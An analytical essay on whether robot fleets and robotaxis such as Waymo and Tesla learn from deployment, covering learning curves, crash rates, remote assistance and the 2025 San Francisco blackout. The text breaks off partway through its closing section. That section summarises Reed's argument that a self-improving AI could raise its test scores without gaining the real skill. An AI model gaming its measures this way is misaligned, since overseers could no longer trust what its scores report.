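Wang and colleagues reported in May 2026 that 16 robots averaged 95% on eight tasks, a score that combines success rates with partial credit. On the four grocery-restocking tasks, the robot either succeeded or failed. The other four tasks were longer, with five to eight steps, and human judges gave each step a full mark, half a mark or nothing. A robot that completes 90% of its steps may finish far fewer than 90% of its jobs. If the steps were independent and any failed step spoiled the result, it would complete a six-step job only 53% of the time.

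Most of the benefit of fleet practice came on the long tasks, because the policy was already scoring 0.97 on the grocery tasks. Practice also improved speed, which success rates don't measure. The fully trained policy finished the long tasks about 24 seconds faster, on average, than one trained only on demonstrations.

Every robot fleet in this study had 16 machines, so the results do not show how performance changes with fleet size. With the same four hours of practice, the team's own method averaged 0.91 on the long tasks, compared with 0.73 for a version of human-corrected learning. Only three robots worked on each long task, yet the scores did not fall as they had with AgiBot's smallest fleets. One difference is that Wang and colleagues mixed the new experience with their older data throughout, which may have prevented a drop.

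*SOP* (2026) describes the system on which that work built. Robots upload their attempts to a central computer and receive an updated policy within seconds or tens of seconds. In tests on jobs such as folding cloth and assembling boxes, the system often at least doubled the success rates that the same learning methods achieved without it. The robots then folded laundry and assembled boxes for more than 36 hours without getting worse.

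*SOP* also reports near-linear scaling, meaning that doubling the number of robots roughly halved the time needed to reach a given level of performance. This would happen with any learning exponent, however small, as long as two robots working for one hour gather as much useful experience as one robot working for two. The result shows that robots can collect experience in parallel, but not how much experience the next improvement will require.

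*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method that the American company Physical Intelligence developed. After each round of practice, a second model learns to estimate how far the robot is from finishing the job. Actions that bring the end closer than expected count as good. The policy then trains on all the data, including the failures, with each action labeled as good or not. When the robot is working, the policy is instructed to produce good actions. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of jobs done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

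### Practice and paid work

Most of these experiments used staged tasks, with people resetting the scene between attempts, so they are much weaker evidence about commercial service than about the value of fleet practice. Amin and colleagues came closest to testing commercial service. Their robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours and assembled boxes that a factory used for real packaging.

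Returns in service could be quite different. The AgiBot robots packed the same kind of phone into the same kind of box all day. That task can go wrong in a limited number of ways, and a fleet can meet nearly all of them in hundreds of hours. In the rare-event calculation, this means that the tail index is small or the list of event types is short, and either would produce a steep learning curve like the one in the table. A robot working in thousands of kitchens would face a much longer list. It would be a mistake to apply an exponent of 1 from phone packing to kitchens or city streets.

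Deployment would also bring variety, which may improve performance more than extra hours would. *Physical AI* reports a study by Lin and colleagues in which people demonstrated tasks using handheld grippers. The success of the resulting policies in new places grew roughly as a power of the number of environments and objects in the training data. Further demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. The study gives some support to both of the first two views. Deployment can supply variety that a laboratory lacks, but Lin's team got that variety by deliberately collecting data in different places. Four people collected enough data in an afternoon to train policies that succeeded about 90% of the time on two tasks in unfamiliar places.

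Experience also has limits that variety won't remove. In a simulation study that *Physical AI* describes, the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed success rate followed

log N = m/(P − c) + n

where P is the precision the task requires, measured as an allowed error in length, m and n are constants, and c is the finest precision the robot can manage. As P approaches c, the number of demonstrations needed rises without limit. A better camera lowers c, and may therefore be a better buy than another thousand demonstrations.

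### Data in the economy

*A Model of the Data Economy*, by Maryam Farboodi and Laura Veldkamp (2021), describes firms that use data to improve their products through better predictions. Each sale produces more data as a by-product, much as deployment does for a fleet. In the model, this feedback makes growth accelerate for a firm with little data.

Returns eventually diminish because a prediction can't be better than perfect. In a simple model, the expected squared error after n equally informative observations is 1/(1 + n). The first observation cuts the error from 1 to 0.5, while the hundredth cuts it from 0.0100 to 0.0099. Farboodi and Veldkamp conclude that accumulating data alone cannot sustain growth indefinitely unless perfect predictions would make output unlimited.

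This is compatible with a steep learning curve. Suppose a taxi's miles per failure keep rising in proportion to its experience. A car that fails once in 10 million miles is twice as reliable as one that fails once in 5 million, but it probably won't earn much more. Physical AI differs from the model in that permission to operate often depends on reaching a standard. An improvement that lifts a car just past that standard may be worth more than all the improvements before it.

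Evidence from real firms is harder to find. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), by Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compares Chinese facial-recognition companies that won contracts with police agencies. Some of the agencies had many surveillance cameras, and others had few. Both kinds of contract bring money and prestige, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of the data. The companies whose contracts gave them access to more data later produced more software for both commercial and government use.

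This suggests that data from serving one customer can help a company build products for others, which is part of what robot companies hope for when they start with narrow jobs. But the data came from cameras the state had already installed, so the companies could learn from it without first making a product good enough to deploy. The outcome was also a count of new software products, which doesn't show how much any one of them improved.

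## What the records of Waymo and Tesla show

To test the three views on the road, researchers would ideally train the same car on different kinds of driving and compare the results. Comparing Waymo and Tesla is a rough substitute. Tesla has far more supervised miles, Waymo has far more driverless miles, and both now run taxis with nobody at the wheel. This is a natural experiment, because no researcher assigned the treatments, but an imperfect one, because each company chose its own approach and the two differ in many other ways.

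If skill comes from the volume of real driving, as Musk has suggested, Tesla should have caught up with Waymo once its fleet had driven enough. If it comes only from driverless service, as Waymo argues, Tesla's billions of supervised miles should have helped little, and its cars should have improved only as their driverless miles grew. People who think capability can be built beforehand would expect neither total miles nor driverless miles to predict much. The third view's prediction is the vaguest, that the records will fit several explanations because each company's software changed along with how the company used it.

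### Musk's thresholds

Musk has changed his estimate of how many miles the volume view requires. He had earlier indicated that 6 billion would be enough, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). By the end of September 2025, Tesla's fleet had logged nearly 6 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (FSD), the software that its customers use under supervision, but its Austin taxis still carried safety monitors. That July, Musk had forecast that driverless Teslas would probably serve half the US population by the end of the year if regulators approved, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla vs. Waymo Continued, & Elon Musk's Big 2025 Robotaxi Rollout Miss* (2025), but they served almost nobody.

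In January 2026 Musk raised the figure to roughly 10 billion, explaining that "Reality has a super long tail of complexity." CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) points out that he was replying to a post about NVIDIA's self-driving plans, so the figure also indicated how far behind a new rival would be. Tesla's total at the time was about 7.3 billion.

That same month, Tesla began offering rides with no monitor in "a few" Austin cars (Claims Journal, 2026). The first driverless rides came well before the fleet reached Musk's threshold. He may have meant something more ambitious than a few taxis in one city, such as letting customers sleep in their own cars. The supervised fleet passed 10 billion miles in May, but customers still had to watch the road.

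Passing 10 billion miles was a weak test of Musk's claim. He spoke of training data, but the total counts miles driven with FSD engaged, and it isn't clear how much training data that represents. Tesla uploads only selected clips from those miles, and it also trains on manual driving, which the total leaves out. Miles from early versions of the software, which needed frequent correction, count the same as recent ones. Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack 'Safe Unsupervised' FSD* reports that only about 3.7 billion of the miles were in cities, where robotaxis mostly work.

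### Tesla's driverless miles

Tesla had driven relatively few driverless miles until the autumn of 2026. The company announced 380,000 miles on July 22 (Fox Business, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*) and 1 million on September 3 (Electrek, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). Its first robotaxi safety report gave a total of about 3.1 million miles up to October 18, according to a machine-written summary (DoNews, *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告*, 2026). Tesla announced 10 million miles on December 2.

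| Date in 2026 | Tesla's reported total | Average miles per week since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | 380,000 | |
| September 3 | 1 million | 100,000 |
| October 18 | 3.1 million | 330,000 |
| December 2 | 10 million | 1.1 million |

The weekly average more than tripled from each period to the next. But Tesla called the miles in its December total "autonomous", after calling the earlier ones "unsupervised". Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether the December total included supervised rides or testing before paid service began. The DoNews summary also lists California among the places covered in October, and Tesla's taxis there have had employees at the wheel.

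Most of the 10 million miles were probably driverless. By July, Tesla had driven about 2.1 million paid miles with a human supervisor. Adding those to the driverless total would have given 3.1 million by early September, but Tesla reported that figure six weeks later, after much more driving. The October total therefore can't include many supervised miles. After that, the fleet's pace nearly tripled to about 230,400 miles a day, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里* (2026). At that pace, the fleet would add 6 to 7 million miles by December 2, bringing the total to roughly 10 million. This estimate isn't conclusive, because the daily figure could include some supervised cars.

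### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo's record is easier to follow. It reported its first million rider-only miles in early 2023. Its total rose from 220.6 million at the end of March 2026 to 271.3 million at the end of June, an increase of 50.7 million, or about 3.9 million a week. Phoenix accounts for 92 million of the total, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82 million and Los Angeles for 67 million.

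In October, Musk declared that the race "was never a real contest" after Tesla's driverless cars covered 438,000 miles in Austin in one week, compared with Waymo's 406,000. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, explains that this compared Tesla's latest and best week with Waymo's weekly average for April to June. Nationwide, Tesla's best week came to 558,000 miles, a seventh of Waymo's average. By early December, Tesla's reported pace had reached 1.6 million miles a week. Waymo's spring average was still about 2.4 times that, and Waymo may well have grown since, but its figures appear about three months after each quarter ends.

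### Whether Waymo's cars got safer

Crash rates measure capability better than mileage, which a company can raise simply by sending out more cars. Through June 2026, Waymo reported 0.67 crashes involving an injury per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. In an independent analysis of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

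This shows that the cars are good, but not that driverless experience made them good. Showing that would require a crash rate that falls as the miles accumulate. Waymo reported 82% fewer airbag crashes than the human benchmark over its first 127 million miles, and the reduction is still 82% over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's crashes had followed Duane's rule with a learning exponent of 0.5, more than doubling the miles would have cut the cumulative crash rate by about a third, and the reduction would now be about 88%.

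The exponent looks close to zero on this measure, though other explanations are possible. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and 34 of its 79 airbag crashes were front-to-rear collisions. If other drivers caused many of these by running into the Waymo, better software could prevent only some of them. Waymo also kept moving into new areas, which could have hidden an improvement on familiar streets. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that the number of crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell.

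Progress seems greater on serious injuries, where the reduction grew from 90% to 95%. But the newer figure is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers, and three crashes are far too few to fit a learning curve.

### Why Waymo led

Waymo's lead is strong evidence against the idea that sheer volume of miles is what matters most. In mid-2026, its total driverless miles were less than 3% of the supervised miles Tesla's fleet had driven by May. Waymo also didn't need billions of supervised miles to start. According to Kothari, it had driven about 20 million autonomous miles on public roads by 2020, about one five-hundredth of Musk's threshold.

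By mid-2025, Tesla's cars had driven billions of supervised miles, but their software still needed close supervision. Data collected by volunteers and reported by Fortune (2025) showed a critical disengagement, in which the driver had to take over to avoid danger, about once every 340 miles. Many of these events would not have ended in a crash, but a taxi that needed a driver to intervene that often could not have operated without one.

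Waymo's lead is evidence against the idea that more supervised driving is enough, but the reason for the lead is less clear. Waymo attributes it to driverless experience. Simulation may also explain it, since by January 2026 the company said it had driven more than 20 billion simulated miles, nearly three times Tesla's supervised total at the time. Someone who counts simulated driving as experience could argue that Waymo had more of it all along. The lead is therefore consistent with both Waymo's explanation and the view that capability can be built before deployment.

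### Whether Tesla's miles paid off late

Tesla's growth since the summer of 2026 is the best evidence for the volume view. Its supervised fleet passed 10 billion miles in May, and its driverless fleet began to grow quickly soon afterwards. Tesla's reported driverless total rose from 1 million to 10 million miles in three months. Waymo had 1 million in early 2023, and The Washington Times (2024) reported more than 22 million by September 2024. If Waymo's growth was steady, the same increase took it a little over a year.

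The early safety figures are also good. Tesla's October report listed no injuries in 3.1 million miles, a distance over which Tesla would expect human drivers to have about nine injury crashes. If the report is complete and the risk was constant, this suggests a rate below about 1 per million miles, roughly a third of the human rate. The record is even compatible with Waymo's rate, which would give about a one in eight chance of no injury crashes over that distance.

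Tesla seems to have reached a respectable injury rate with about a hundredth of Waymo's driverless experience, which counts against the strongest version of Waymo's claim. Supervised miles plausibly made up the difference, but they were not the only factor. Tesla ran its Austin taxis with human monitors for months before removing them, so the software did not go straight from customers' cars to driverless service. Tesla also started years later, when developers everywhere had better training methods. In the formula Q = A × E^b, its gains could therefore have come from A as easily as from E.

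The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Over the same months, Tesla removed most of its monitors, opened new cities and introduced the Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. Those decisions would have raised driverless mileage sharply even if the software had not changed. A forecaster who had named 8 or 12 billion miles as the threshold could also have found a burst of growth near the date the fleet passed it.

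However, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a later blog post by a critic of Tesla, reports that crashes rose faster than miles in both the robotaxi fleet and the supervised fleet. From January to September 2026, the supervised fleet had 186% more crashes with airbag deployment on city streets and 160% more on highways than a year earlier. The share of miles driven on city streets also grew from 36% to 42% in about a year, which would raise the overall crash rate even if the software had not changed.

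Supervised crash rates are also a poor measure of the software, because they depend on how closely drivers supervise it. If better software makes drivers less attentive, crashes per mile could rise.

### What else differs between the companies

Waymo and Tesla differ in their sensors and maps as well as in the kind of miles they collect. Waymo's cars use lidar, which measures distance directly, and detailed maps prepared in advance. Tesla's rely mainly on cameras, so their networks have to learn to judge distance from images. Waymo might therefore need less driving of any kind to reach the same skill. Elluswamy told investors in July that Tesla's results showed cars could be safe "with just cameras". If he is right, the extra sensors weren't essential, but they may still have helped Waymo drive safely sooner.

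Some of Tesla's 10 billion miles came from cars that could not run the latest version of its software. A CleanTechnica writer with an older Tesla, for example, reported that it lacked the hardware to run version 14. Such cars record the consequences of an older version's mistakes, and engineers may learn little from those about the mistakes of a newer one.

Location matters at least as much. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix, so the same driver could look more than three times as safe after moving from San Francisco to Phoenix. Most of Tesla's taxis operate in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions than other states. As of October, they also ran only between 6 a.m. and midnight, according to DoNews.

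Some of this reflects regulation. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (June 2026) reported that regulatory restrictions were limiting Tesla's plans for rapid growth. But Tesla had logged only 562 autonomous test miles in California since 2016, while Waymo logged more than 13 million before receiving its commercial driverless permit, according to EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026). California's 50,000-mile test requirement is an outside barrier, but Tesla could have driven most of those miles in a few weeks if it had chosen to test there.

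Austin allows a fairer comparison because both companies operate there. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) covers the crashes Tesla had reported there by February. Fortune (2026) calculated a rate of one crash per 57,000 miles, for a fleet that mostly had safety monitors aboard. Waymo had reported about 50 incidents in the city over what must have been more than 10 million miles, or at least 200,000 miles per incident. The gap is large enough to be meaningful, although Fortune counted only paid miles, which overstates Tesla's crash rate. Tesla's reports also included minor bumps, such as backing into a pole at 1 mph.

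Waymo's early record in Austin was also flawed. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Austin was the only one of four cities where the insurance institute found that Waymo had more police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo's own figures, which run to June 2026 and count injury-causing crashes instead, show 84% fewer than the human benchmark there. The difference could reflect learning, but the two studies count different kinds of crashes.

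Finally, the companies may accept different amounts of risk. If two companies had identical software, the bolder one would remove its safety drivers first, and its driverless miles would start growing sooner. The date of a company's first driverless ride therefore depends partly on how cautious the company is. Waymo might have been able to expand years earlier by tolerating more crashes, and Tesla might still have monitors in its cars if it were more cautious.

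### Failures found in service

Service has revealed failures that do not show up in mileage totals or crash rates. In 2025, Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses and stalled at traffic lights that had gone dark. In March 2026, one blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Incidents like this rarely appear in the data companies must send to the federal government, because the reporting order covers crashes (thevergetoday.pages.dev, 2026). Waymo could therefore have learned a lot from service even if its airbag figures did not improve.

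These cases partly support Waymo's claim that only driving exposes new problems. Stopped school buses and dark traffic lights are not extremely rare, and developers can stage both on a closed track. As with most of the surprises in the factories von Hippel and Tyre studied, the developers could have found these problems beforehand if they had known which conditions to test.

The school bus failures also don't fit the rare-event calculation, in which only very rare events can still be new to a fleet after 100 million miles. It assumes that developers notice the first failure of each type, but when a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone, the trip may look uneventful. Developers can learn of a failure in driverless service only if the operator's software, or somebody outside the car, recognises it as one.

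A fix also takes time, during which the rest of the fleet keeps driving. At 3.9 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would cover about 23 million miles in the six weeks the work-zone fix took, so a failure that happened once per million miles would occur about 23 more times before the fix was complete. Waymo reduced that risk by keeping its cars off freeways. *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars 'pet destroyers'* (Price, 2026) reports that Tesla's expansion plans include a similar precaution, screening for dangerous railroad crossings, and describes a Tesla update intended to detect animals better at night.

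### When service stops

Interruptions in service look like a good way to measure how much deployment matters, because if a company's cars stop improving when it loses its service, deployment presumably caused the improvement. Cruise, which like Waymo ran robotaxis in California, suspended its service after a safety incident in October 2023. It kept filing reports with the state, which showed zero trips until at least mid-2024, according to Our World in Data's *Total monthly distance traveled by passengers* (2026).

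Cruise's suspension reveals very little about the loop. Cruise stopped driving because of a failure in service, so Waymo may already have been improving faster. The incident could also have slowed development by affecting Cruise's budget, staff or relations with regulators. And because Cruise ran no trips during the suspension, there are no service records to show whether its software got better or worse. An interruption unrelated to the cars' performance, such as a labour dispute at the depots, would be more useful if the same company then resumed service on the same streets.

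Waymo's freeway pause in 2026 is slightly more informative because the rest of its service continued. The company developed its work-zone fix and began deploying it before its cars returned to freeways, so it could learn from failures it had already recorded without more freeway driving. However, it would not have discovered any new freeway failures during its two months off those roads.

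## What operators learn outside the model

The three views also differ on whether lessons from deployment count as capability. Much of what an operator learns is never stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Waymo's better tracking of road closures after the work-zone failures is one example. Whether such lessons make the system more capable depends on whether "the system" means only the model or also the operation around it.

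### Help from an office

Driverless vehicles can get help from staff in an office, but companies differ over what those staff may do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that its staff can only give advice, and that a truck will pull over safely if nobody answers. Waymo's staff also advise, for example by suggesting a path around an obstacle, and the car's software can reject the suggestion. Tesla wrote to the senator that its staff can drive a stuck car directly as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Baidu goes further in China, where remote drivers steer, brake and accelerate with vehicle-like controls, according to Stanford CIS.

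Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars but have since loosened the rule. Wong, in *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of six vehicles per remote worker now and 26 by 2035. The gap between six and 43 may be smaller than it looks, because Waymo's figure counts only agents on duty. Staffing one desk around the clock takes at least four people, so Waymo's 70 desks imply about 300 employees, or ten vehicles per employee.

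The number of agents an operator needs is roughly

agents = cars × requests per car per hour × hours per request

A better model reduces the number of requests, and better tools and training reduce the time each one takes. Some of the gain has clearly come from the software. Staff at the Chinese company Pony.ai told Wong that in 2022 a car would stop behind a parked vehicle and wait for guidance, but now it usually drives around it. Waymo says its requests per mile have also fallen significantly, but it keeps the figures secret. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that the rate of stops in which remote staff helped a car was 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. That doesn't refute Waymo's claim, because two quarters is a short period and the software resolves most requests before anyone replies.

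### Maps, pick-up points and a blackout

Staffing that works on an ordinary day can fail when many cars request help at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a person's confirmation before going. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that requests began to far exceed normal at about 5 p.m., and that some cars stood at intersections waiting for a reply. It suspended service an hour later. Between noon and 11 p.m. its fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, though not all were at dark lights. Waymo's representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

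This can happen even if no car drives badly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70 agents each need 20 seconds per request, so together they can answer 210 a minute. If 200 cars each drive for two minutes between requests, they send at most 100 a minute and hardly wait. With 800 cars, requests would reach up to 400 a minute, more than the agents can answer. Each car could then get only one answer every 800/210 = 3.8 minutes, driving for two of those minutes and standing still for the other 1.8.

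Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there more context and reduces requests. In the example, halving the requests would bring demand down to 200 a minute and clear most of the queue. Zoox, another robotaxi company, puts fewer cars on the road when its remote staff are too busy.

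Marking a blackout updates the map temporarily, and more permanent corrections can spread through a fleet in a similar way. One car's sensors detect a difference from the stored map, such as a moved kerb. Software or staff then confirm the change, and the operator sends it to the other cars. The driving model stays the same, but cars that have never visited the street now have the right information about it.

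Pick-up points also improve through use. During heavy rain in Guangzhou, a passenger whose Pony.ai car had already arrived asked to be taken closer to a shopping mall, and a remote worker arranged a short diversion. If the company then added a sheltered stop near the mall to its map, later passengers wouldn't have to call. Operators have to negotiate for some stopping places. Airports, for example, issue their own permits and decide where cars may collect people, so even an operator with excellent software may have nowhere to stop at the terminal.

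### Empty miles

Dispatch, or deciding where each car goes next, determines how much of a fleet's driving serves passengers. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of them without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the second quarter. Total mileage rose 18% while rides fell 3%, to 4.08 million.

Until then, the share of Waymo's miles driven with a passenger aboard had risen from 47% in January 2025 to 59% in the second quarter of 2026, according to state filings compiled by Platform Aeronaut. Waymo may have become better at positioning its cars, but having more customers would have helped on its own, because the next passenger is then likely to be nearer.

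An empty car may be on its way to collect a passenger or may have no ride assigned. Miles with no ride assigned rose 50% in the third quarter, while miles driven to collect passengers stayed at about 15% of all miles. The setback therefore came almost entirely from cars with no ride assigned. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been preparing new territory, or that cars were badly spread out while freeways were only partly open again. None of these would make the driving software worse. Empty cars also gather driving experience, so some miles that look wasteful for dispatching may still help the model.

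### Ambulances and fire engines

In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to driverless-car developers about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison did not name a company, but Axios (2026) said the letter was clearly aimed at Waymo, whose car had blocked the ambulance in Austin in March.

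In late May, a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked fire trucks on their way to a burning apartment building, according to local media reports cited in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* cites a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six incidents through March in which responders had to take control of Waymo cars themselves.

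Morrison called the inability to handle such scenes "a functional insufficiency" and said the scenes were not edge cases. That places the fault in the car, which is surely right when a car doesn't respond to a flare. But the length of a blockage also depends on procedure. A firefighter needs to know how to move the car or whom to call, and the person who answers needs the authority to act. Waymo has incident managers with public-safety experience on duty around the clock, and a specialised remote team that deals with police. If these teams halved the time taken to clear a car from an ambulance's path, more patients would reach hospital sooner, even if the car still stopped in the wrong place.

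### A robot's forearm

Engineers also learn from service which parts break. The robot maker Figure ran its second humanoid, Figure 02, at a BMW plant in South Carolina for 11 months. The robot picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a welding fixture to within 5 millimetres. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that it loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours of running.

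The forearm caused more hardware failures than any other part. Figure had packed three directions of movement into a small space that was hard to cool, along with a circuit board that relayed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. For the next model, Figure 03, engineers removed that board and the cables that flexed as the wrist moved, and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer. Figure 03 has since gone to the same plant for a harder job, putting parts in sequence, according to Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW*.

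Figure's promotional account gives a target of over 99% accurate placement per shift but no result, and it omits how often the forearm failed. It is also unclear whether the robot had to work in a real factory to reveal the weakness, since 1,250 hours is only 52 days of continuous running on a test rig. But the rig would have had to reproduce the right movements and heat, and engineers would have had to suspect the forearm or test the whole robot. Figure could not send the fix to its existing robots as a software update, and instead built a new generation and retired the old one.

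### How the definition moves the line

The same improvement can count as a gain in capability or in deployment, depending on where one draws the system's boundary.

| Improvement | Capability means the model alone | Capability means the machine, with its software, maps and hardware | Capability means the whole service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns to recognise flares | Capability | Capability | Capability |
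| Figure redesigns the wrist | Deployment | Capability | Capability |
| Cars receive a map of the blackout | Deployment | Capability | Capability |
| Remote staff answer faster | Deployment | Deployment | Capability |
| Dispatch reduces empty miles | Deployment | Deployment | Capability |

How someone defines capability can change how they read a company's history. Suppose a fleet doubles its rides in a year with the same model, because its staff answer faster and its cars wait in better places. From these same facts, someone who equates capability with the model will conclude that capability stood still and obstacles to deployment fell away, while someone who means the whole service will conclude that capability grew through use.

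Whether the need for remote help is rising can depend on how it is measured. Remote-help stops per mile were flat between the second and third quarters of 2026, so the machine looks no better or worse. But each ride involved more miles without a passenger, so stops per 100 rides rose by about a fifth, from about 3.3 to 4.0.

No laboratory test can measure capability under the broad definition. Before the San Francisco blackout, a single car at a dark traffic light, with an agent free to reply, would have passed any test. The trouble came from hundreds of cars sharing one staff. Operators can rehearse parts of a service, and Waymo trains its agents on recordings of real events, but someone has to think of a situation before anyone can rehearse it. The broad definition also makes it harder to say how a car would perform if every barrier vanished today, because that scenario assumes an experienced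 staff, which a company can't simply hire.

The narrow definition is more useful for comparing models, but it leaves out too much to predict how many people will ride in driverless cars next year.

### A new city

Research on older industries suggests that this kind of knowledge spreads unevenly between producers. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple, 1990) examines American shipyards that built the same type of cargo ship during the Second World War. Yards that started later were more productive at the outset than the early yards had been, so some knowledge had reached them. But once they were building ships, they seemed to gain nothing further from what other yards learned.

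Waymo has a similar head start when it expands. It launched its Phoenix service in 2020, about three years after its first driverless tests on public roads in 2017. In Tampa, the first public rides came just over nine months after the November 2025 announcement, according to the dates in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). The two intervals begin at different stages, so comparing them overstates or understates the improvement by an unknown amount, but the difference is large.

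The number of cities has also grown faster. InsideEVs listed five in 2025, and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that launches in Tampa, Denver and San Diego brought the total to 14 in September 2026. This is weaker evidence of learning, because a company with enough money can prepare several cities at once even if each takes as much work as before.

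Waymo's remote staff in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines support the whole fleet, so a new city gets experienced help on its first day. But local knowledge has to be built up again in each city. Pony.ai's trainees must learn the roads and stopping places, and one drew her own maps to memorise them. Each city's fire departments also need training.

Waymo has described the balance differently to different audiences. It told California's regulators that they should not require a new attestation when an established operator expands, because the vehicles already have on-road experience. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says that each new area brings new uncertainty and risk, and that the company applies all twelve of its readiness criteria before entering one. The positions are compatible, since Waymo objected to the paperwork, not the checks, but *Safe to Deploy* is the better guide to how much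 work remains in a new city.

### Another company

Knowledge moves less easily between companies. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) found that pizza shops learned from other shops with the same owner but not from those with different owners, even within the same chain. Robotaxi companies have stronger reasons to keep what they learn to themselves. Waymo refused to give Senator Markey its ratio of operators to vehicles, its manuals or its fallback procedures, arguing that they would reveal too much to competitors. Markey's office (2026) found "a patchwork of safety practices across the industry".

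Operators do share some lessons in writing. Aurora helped an industry group define remote assistance, and the group published guidance in 2023 on topics such as staff training. Waymo had an outside auditor check its programme against that guidance. A new company can learn from such a standard that it needs trained agents, but probably not how many it will need during a power cut.

### Forgetting

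Operators can also lose what they have learned, when staff leave or a routine falls out of use. Argote and her colleagues represented this with a stock of knowledge K that shrinks each month unless production renews it:

K(this month) = λ × K(last month) + output this month

Here λ is the share of knowledge that survives a month. Their estimate for the shipyards was about 0.75, which would leave 3% of the original stock after a year without production. At steady output, the stock would level off at 1/(1 − 0.75), or four months' worth of production. Peter Thompson's later study of the same shipbuilding programme found much slower forgetting, so 0.75 is probably too low.

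A model's saved weights do not fade in this way, although retraining can damage an old skill. Remote staff can lose skills as shipyard workers do, and Waymo makes its remote agents recertify every six months.

In WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* (2026), Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency department, described "backsliding of some things that had improved". The city's fire chief said Waymo cars were frequently blocking fire stations, behaviour his department hadn't seen in a few years.

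The problem may have returned because of forgetting or a new software release, but there were also far more cars on the road. Driverless mileage in California more than doubled between March 2025 and March 2026, so a fire station could have seen twice as many blockages with no change in the rate per mile. To distinguish these causes, an investigator would need the rate of blockages per mile before and after each software release and each change in procedure. Waymo could calculate these rates, but the fire department can't because it can count only the cars outside its stations.

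## Whether takeoff in the physical world must wait for deployment

People have so far done most of the research behind self-driving cars and robots, while the machines have supplied the experience. Some forecasters expect AI to take over the research too. Each generation of AI could then build a better successor, and software might improve faster and faster inside a data centre even if the number of chips barely grew. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. In the formula Q = A × E^b, it would raise A, the state of research, perhaps enormously, but it would not directly raise E, the machines' experience in the world.

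Such an AI might soon be able to drive, weld and fix boilers, or it might first need machines to gather experience. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) describes optimists who think the world could start to change within months of that point. Sceptics think the necessary advances could take five years, 20 years or longer.

### Nothing to practise on

The fullest case for waiting comes from Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy group GovAI, expects an AI that improves itself in isolation to raise its test scores without getting much better at the work the tests stand for. The argument has five steps:

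1. Nobody gets good at most tasks without practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most tasks.
3. More efficient learning can't fix this, because in most cases the data don't exist.
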